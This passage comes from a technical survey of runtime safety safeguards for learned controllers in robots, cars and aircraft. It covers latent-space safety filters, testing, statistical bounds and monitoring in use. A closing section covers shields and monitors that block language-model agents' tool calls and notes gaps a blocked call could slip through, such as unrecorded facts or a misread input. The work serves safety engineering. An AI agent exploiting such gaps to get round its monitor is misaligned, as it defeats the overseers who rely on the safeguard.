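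The methods above need a model of the robot's motion, which is hard to write for tasks such as lifting an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both the model and the fallback from recorded data. A neural network called a world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent* z, and predicts how an action will change z. People label recorded images as failures or non-failures, and a classifier learns from these labels to give failures a negative score ℓ(z).

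Some situations are not yet failures but can no longer be saved, such as when the robot has already yanked the bag upwards. To find these, a reinforcement learning algorithm approximates a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted latent after action a. V(z) is the lowest score along the future path if the robot acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The module carries out the learned policy's action if V(z′) is above a small threshold. Otherwise, it takes the action that leads to the highest V.

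The world model, the classifier and V are all learned approximations. If they were exact, the method would resemble a shield. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, so the evidence is experimental.

One test used a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a task for which the correct answer could be computed for comparison. Of 250 starting states from which the car could stay safe, the fallback kept it safe from 240 when using images and from 246 when given the true state. In a harder simulation, where a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over its neighbours, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20% over 50 runs and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

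The filter was also tested on a real robot arm that lifted open bags of Skittles, using a policy that tended to spill them. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. These bags are stiffer, and the world model had no data on how they move.

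A filter also needs retraining when the definition of failure changes. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this by letting the user specify the failure with an image at run time.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can make a dangerous action look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a model had no training data on a car entering a particular forbidden area. The model predicted that the car would jump from that area to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns that entering the area is harmless.

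Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent and measure how much their predictions disagree. Large disagreement suggests that the training data did not cover the situation, so the filter treats it as a failure and steers the robot away from it. Checking whether the predicted latent looks familiar is not enough, because the false prediction of a safe car looks normal.

They set the disagreement threshold with conformal prediction, using only familiar data, so the guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one. The guarantee for the taxiing aircraft does limit missed faults, because Sinha and colleagues had recorded examples of faults.

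### Dangers that the camera does not show

More data of the same kind does not help if the sensors never record the dangerous quantity. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With both an ordinary and a thermal camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it failed in 17 of 20.

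Kim and colleagues estimated how much each camera reduced the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot. The ordinary camera removed about 22% of it, and the thermal camera 80%. Accuracy made the ordinary camera look more informative than it was, because most images were safe and a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". A simple classifier identified overheating with 87% accuracy from the ordinary camera's images and 97% from the thermal camera's.

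They then trained a world model that received ordinary images but had to predict thermal ones as well. The robot no longer needed a thermal camera during operation, and it lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The training had taught it that lifting prevents overheating, but its images contained no more information about temperature than before. It therefore could not judge when the wax was about to overheat, and it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

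In another experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then calibrated both models on these 50 spills, aiming to miss about 12% of future ones. The robot switched to the fallback when the predicted probability of a spill reached 2% with the camera-only model, or 24% with the model that also used the touch sensor. Each version spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only version allowed it in 18% of trials and the version with the touch sensor in 60%. Calibration can thus limit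 spills equally well without the touch sensor, but the robot then blocks most safe movements.

### One decision for two situations

A world model can also discard information that the camera does provide. If a safe and a dangerous situation have the same latent, every filter that uses this latent must treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse for this reason.

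Mootz and colleagues divide recorded latents and actions into cells of similar cases. Suppose one cell contains 80 safe actions and another contains 20 safe actions and one dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block the dangerous action only by also refusing the 20 safe actions in its cell, or 20% of all safe actions. They call this share the *overlap* and prove that no such filter can refuse a smaller share if it blocks every recorded dangerous action. A trained filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare latents but is not a minimum for the share of safe actions that the filter in use must refuse.

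Their test was a simulated ball in a maze with a block in a random place, visible only to the camera. A refused action made the ball brake. They compared three ways of training the latent. One used the planner's world model without safety labels, another added the labels to that model's training, and the last trained a separate network on the labels alone. The overlap was about 96%, 95% and 45%. They then set each filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of dangerous actions:

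| Latent used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Dangers caused by the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, but the planner's latent contained almost no information about the block. The filter using that latent met the 2% target by rejecting nearly all dangerous actions involving walls, while accepting 15% of those involving the block. A designer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each kind of danger.

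With the separate network, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter. The share of runs that ended in a collision with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The proof of the 2% limit assumes that the ball's motion is deterministic, that braking always works from the states in question, and that new dangers come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, but the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal, so the proof does not cover the planner's runs.

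## Testing the safeguard and checking it in use

A safety proof covers a model and a design, so whoever approves the finished system also needs evidence about the machine and its code. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, checking that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, checking that it meets its users' needs. A shield that keeps a robot from hitting anyone can pass verification but fail validation if the robot parks in front of emergency exits.

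An assessor can ask for the following, in this order, because a failure early in the list usually means repeating the later steps:

1. Evidence that the model covers the real system.
2. A search for deadlocks.
3. The longest time a decision can take, compared with the control period (the time between decisions).
4. Tests with injected sensor and actuator faults.
5. Tests of the switch to the fallback and of the switch back.
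6. Proof that the code matches the verified design.

### Comparing the model with the machine

Engineers can record real runs and check that each one is possible in the model. For an avoid shield, every recorded change of state must be a transition in the model, and the model must allow every sensor reading in the state where it was recorded. This check requires an independent measurement of the true state, for example from cameras around the test area, because a transition missing from the model may not show up in the agent's own sensor readings.

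Jäger and colleagues also tested their delivery robot in a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, as a step between the idealized simulation and the real runs described earlier. With a look-ahead of one control period and a single fallback, the simulated robot strayed up to 3.3 m from the path on a gentle curve, and the real one strayed up to 6.4 m on a curve of the same radius. With a look-ahead of ten periods and both fallbacks, the simulated robot stayed within 0.9 m on a difficult winding path, but the real one still exceeded the 1 m limit on a circular track. The realistic simulator showed the model's error but underestimated its size, so the final tests have to use the real machine.

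### Deadlocks and late decisions

For a small model, a program can check every reachable belief support and list the deadlocks, where the shield allows no action. For a larger model, testers can run many simulations with policies that act at random or deliberately seek deadlocks, because a trained policy visits few situations. Counting violations does not reveal deadlocks. Yang and Yoshida's most permissive shield, for example, prevented every collision but often left short-sighted agents with no safe action. The assessor should also ask what the machine does when a deadlock occurs.

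Timing tests also need varied surroundings. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) put a decision module on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The module had 25 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period to compute where the car could go. Each pass of the computation stops when it finds a possible collision, so decisions generally took longer on an open track than among obstacles. A timing test with many obstacles could therefore miss the slowest decisions.

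The module overran its 25-millisecond limit in up to 2.8% of decisions on average on a laptop, but in only 0.03% on the car's own computer at 1 m/s. Still, the slowest decision in each run averaged 31.6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 17.8, so some may have taken longer than the whole control period. The researchers used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a task finishes on time.

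The longest time measured in a test is only a lower limit on the longest possible time. To find an upper limit, engineers have to analyse the code and the processor. Alternatively, they can make late decisions harmless, as Black-Box Simplex does by continuing with a plan it has already checked.

### Injecting faults and forcing switches

A good learned policy seldom comes near the switching boundary, so ordinary runs provide little evidence about whether the switch works. Testers should replace the learned policy with a bad one and start the machine close to the boundary. The braking car, for example, needs 17.35 m of free road at 10 m/s. If it starts with 17.3 m, the fallback must take over immediately. If it starts with 17.4 m, a policy that accelerates as hard as it can may act for half a second, and the car must still stop before the wall.

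Testers can then freeze a sensor, shift, delay or cut off its readings, weaken the brakes, or jam the steering. They should inject each fault while the learned policy has control, while the fallback has control, and at the moment of switching. A fault that disables both controllers, such as rain on a shared camera, deserves the most attention. Some faults should exceed the limits that the design assumes, because the safety proof does not cover them and the test can show whether the machine detects them.

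Testing the switch back to the learned policy requires a test policy that behaves well just long enough to regain control. Musau and colleagues return control after 30 consecutive safe proposals, which takes 1.5 seconds, so a tester could write a policy that makes 30 safe proposals and then steers toward a wall. The module should catch the dangerous proposal every time. Testers should also confirm that a policy that has recovered regains control, and count how often control changes.

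### Matching the code to the proof

A small coding error can make a safeguard unsafe even when the theorem behind it is sound. As earlier sections noted, several papers print a safety condition backwards, and a programmer who copied one would introduce such an error. Testers can look for these errors by comparing the program's decisions with those of a slow, simple reference version on millions of states, concentrating on those near the boundary. These tests can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out, which requires a formal proof about the code itself.

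The settings used in testing must also match those of the delivered machine. Jäger and colleagues' module uses nearby waypoints to estimate how sharply the path curves. It used five on each side in the idealized simulation, but 30 on the real robot to filter out noise. Using more waypoints can make a sharp bend look gentler than it is, so the module may rely on a fallback that can't handle the bend. The assessor should therefore ask for the settings used in each test and compare them with the machine's.

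### What to measure

A safeguard that always leaves the fallback in charge may cause no violations, so the number of violations is not enough to judge it. A test report should include these measures:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Violations | Count the runs in which the system enters a bad state, and give the total number of runs |
| Interventions | Count the times the safeguard changes or replaces an action, per hour and by cause |
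| Needless interventions | Replay each intervention in a simulator without the safeguard, and count those where the learned policy stays safe |
| Time in fallback | Give the share of running time and the longest single stretch |
| Lost performance | Compare task results with and without the safeguard from the same starting points |

A replay shows only one possible future, but the safeguard has to allow for all of them, so testers should replay each intervention many times with different disturbances. Some interventions will still look needless because the guarantee also covers rare events.

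Reporting the cause of each intervention matters because the safeguard itself can be at fault. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that a safeguard for language-model agents blocked 1,702 calls to software tools. Of these, 1,613 broke a policy rule, 17 had arguments in the wrong form, and 72 were blocked because of faults in an adapter. Given only the total, readers would have mistaken those 72 for averted dangers.

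### What a clean test record proves

Suppose each episode has the same probability *p* of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of *n* episodes without a violation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this probability equals 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 5,000 episodes without a violation, the bound is about 0.06% per episode, or one violation in about 1,670 episodes.

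Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold for commercial aviation of one failure per billion flight hours. To support that rate by testing alone, an aircraft would have to fly three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. If each of the 5,000 episodes lasts one minute, they add up to 83 hours, and the bound on the failure rate is 3.6% per hour. The rest of the argument has to come from a proof, with tests to check the proof's assumptions. In the grid experiments, too, the shielded agents' zero violations followed from a theorem.

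The same calculation applies to late decisions. Jäger and colleagues timed 81,749 decisions, a little over an hour of driving at 20 decisions per second, and none was late. Even if the decision times are independent, this result is consistent with up to 2.6 late decisions per hour.

Episodes are often less independent than they look. If 5,000 episodes take place on only 50 maps, and the map largely determines whether the robot crashes, the test is closer to 50 trials, and the bound rises from 0.06% to 5.8%. The test conditions must also resemble those in use, and a new learned policy needs new tests if the bound is for the complete system.

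If the safeguard has a proof, a single violation means that one of the proof's assumptions is false or that the code doesn't match the design. Engineers should find the cause before they resume counting, even if the average rate still looks acceptable.

### Evidence from vehicles

In their racing-car study, Musau and colleagues tested three steering programs with and without a Simplex safeguard. One program followed the centre line of the track, and another steered towards the widest gap. The third was a neural network trained on camera images to imitate the centre-line program. The safeguard computed every position the car could reach in the next second if it held the proposed command. If any of these overlapped with a wall, an obstacle or another car's predicted path, the safeguard switched to a fallback, a slower gap-following program that drove at up to 0.3 m/s and stopped within 0.5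 m of an obstacle.

The researchers simulated 12 combinations of speed, obstacles and number of cars, with five one-minute runs of each. The totals for each program are:

| Steering program | Runs with a collision, no safeguard | Runs with a collision, safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The safeguard helped the first two programs a lot. Collisions increased for the gap-following program, according to the figures in Musau and colleagues' paper, although they write that collisions fell for this program too. With the safeguard on, all ten of its collisions happened at the lowest speed, in two setups where it had never crashed without the safeguard. In those setups, the share of its commands that the module judged safe fell from 88% to about 17%, so the fallback was probably in control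 most of the time. The fallback drove more slowly than the other cars, which drove at 0.5 m/s, so they may have run into it.

The safeguard lacks two things that the Simplex proof requires. Nobody had verified the fallback, and the module checked only whether the learned command was safe for one second, not whether the fallback could recover afterwards. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car could therefore enter a state where it could not avoid a collision. They eliminated the remaining collisions by making the module look much further ahead, but the fallback then had control far more often.

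They also measured the cost of uncertainty, using the neural network. They allowed the constants in the car's motion model to vary within a range, and compared runs where the module knew the car's position with runs where it had to consider many position estimates. The table shows how much of the time the network kept control:

| Uncertainty in the motion model | Known position | Estimated position |
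|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 15% | 76% | 65% |
| 25% | 56% | 52% |
| 35% | 39% | 33% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Having to estimate the position made little difference at first because the model of the car's motion was good. At 45% uncertainty, the position and motion errors together made the predicted area so large that the network almost never drove. A better motion model can therefore partly make up for a weak position sensor. These results and the collision counts come from simulation. The tests on the real car measured computing time.

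The F-16 rescue of 2016 shows that an automatic recovery can work in service. To estimate how often the system fails, an assessor would also need counts of flight hours, false alarms, and dangerous situations in which it did not act. Hobbs and colleagues list uses of run-time assurance in road vehicles, air traffic control and spacecraft, but wide use doesn't show how often these systems fail. Compliance with ASTM F3269, an aviation industry standard for run-time assurance, is useful evidence about how a developer worked, but the assessor still needs test results for the particular aircraft.

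### A proposal for foundation models

Engineers have begun to add foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models, to cars and drones. Zheng and colleagues propose a way to assure such systems but report no experiments of their own. In their plan, the foundation model helps interpret the scene, and a separate program turns its output into an explicit list of objects and relations, such as "pedestrian, 12 m ahead, moving left". A Simplex safeguard then checks the resulting behaviour against rules about these objects.

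Testers can use the explicit list to check whether the tests included, for example, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus, instead of counting how many of the network's units were active. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that activating more units does not necessarily reveal more faults. They also warn that if the list omits a pedestrian, the car can hit someone even when all later reasoning is correct.

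They keep proofs and test results separate. A proof can establish which condition the monitor must check, but the alarm threshold may have to come from tests. That threshold is still an empirical estimate, even in a verified monitor. The proposal is sensible, but its central step, proving that the list matches the physical scene, is still an open problem.

### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent receives a task in plain language and carries it out by calling software tools, for example to delete a file or make a payment. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) build a shield for such agents from logs of earlier tasks. A program extracts a few true-or-false facts from the transcript, such as whether the agent can write files or is inside a protected directory, and the shield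 allows certain types of call for each combination of facts. It always allows the fallback call, HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person.

The designers compute the shield as follows:

1. For each combination of facts and type of call, count the outcomes in the logs.
2. Consider all outcome probabilities that are close enough to the observed frequencies.
3. Under the worst of these, compute the highest probability of harm that any sequence of allowed calls could cause within a fixed number of steps.
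4. Remove calls from the allowed set until this probability is below the chosen limit.

In step 2, "close enough" means that the differences between the true and observed probabilities, added up over all outcomes, are at most

β = √( (2/*n*) ln((2ᵏ − 2)*R*/δ) ),

where *n* is the number of logged calls of this kind, *k* ≥ 2 the number of possible outcomes, *R* the number of combinations of facts and calls, and δ the accepted probability that the logs mislead. With *n* = 1,000, *k* = 2, *R* = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.13. The shield must then assume that a harmful outcome that never occurred in 1,000 calls could have a probability of up to 6.4%. Lowering this to 0.1% would take about 4.1 million logged calls.

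The guarantee holds for any language model, so developers can replace the model without computing a new shield. But it assumes that the chosen facts include everything that affects the outcome. Suppose deleting a file is harmless only if a backup exists, and no fact records whether there is one. The shield then treats the deletion the same way with or without a backup. Baheri and Wei calculate how much such gaps can raise the bound on harm. If hidden details can shift the outcome probabilities by half a percentage point, the bound over 20 calls may rise by 10 percentage points.

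Designers must also list every possible outcome of each call, since leaving one out breaks the guarantee, and HALT must always be safe. Assuming that HALT is safe is reasonable for an agent that reads documents, but an agent that halts partway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

In tests that included a simulated file system, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. The 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe outcomes is 0.29% for all seven together, or about 2% for each if the episodes were divided equally. In one test, the logs contained no example of a particular hazard. Baheri and Wei's bound still held, but a simpler method that treated the logged frequencies as exact wrongly classified the system as safe.

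*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses written procedures instead, such as a company's rules for booking travel. Language models translate the procedures into logical formulas, and a program uses these to compute which of the agent's tool calls to block. The shield sees each proposed call exactly, but it relies on another language model to interpret the task and the tools' replies. It has no separate fallback controller. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted step or corrected arguments, and it doesn't let the agent finish until every required step is done.

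Suppose the manual forbids flights for trips under 500 km. If the interpreting model makes the equivalent of a sensor error and misreads a distance of 450 km as 540, the shield may allow the flight even though its logic is correct. Anand and colleagues also say that agreement between the formulas and their test cases does not prove that the formulas capture every rule in the manual. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly uses "certified" to mean that a guarantee holds for fixed facts or under stated assumptions about chance, not that an agent's actions are safe in every sense.

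### Signs of trouble in use

Assumptions behind a safeguard can fail long after testing. The clearest sign is an observation that is impossible under the model, which leaves the belief support empty. The machine should then switch to a fallback that does not need the belief support, save the recent history and stay in fallback until engineers have found the cause. Resetting the tracker to treat every state as possible may be acceptable after a brief sensor error, but it would hide a lasting fault.

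A rising intervention rate is harder to interpret. Suppose tests found an average of two interventions per hour. If interventions are independent and the average hasn't changed, five or more will occur in about one hour out of 19, and eight or more in about one hour out of 900. A single hour with five interventions is therefore weak evidence that the rate has risen. A real increase may come from a worn part, a new environment or an update to the learned policy. The safeguard itself can also be at fault. Jäger and colleagues' robot once switched to its fallback for a single control period because the navigation software had redrawn the path with a sudden jump.

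An unexpected fall in interventions needs attention too. The learned policy may have improved, but a distance sensor stuck at "clear" would also reduce interventions. Engineers can tell the two apart by placing a known obstacle in front of the sensor during maintenance, or by comparing its readings with another sensor's.

Operators should investigate late decisions before they cause harm. A growing map, a software update or an overheated processor can slow the module gradually, so operators should track the slowest decisions as well as the average. If the module continues with a stored plan whenever it is late, the machine may appear to work normally while relying on that plan more and more often.
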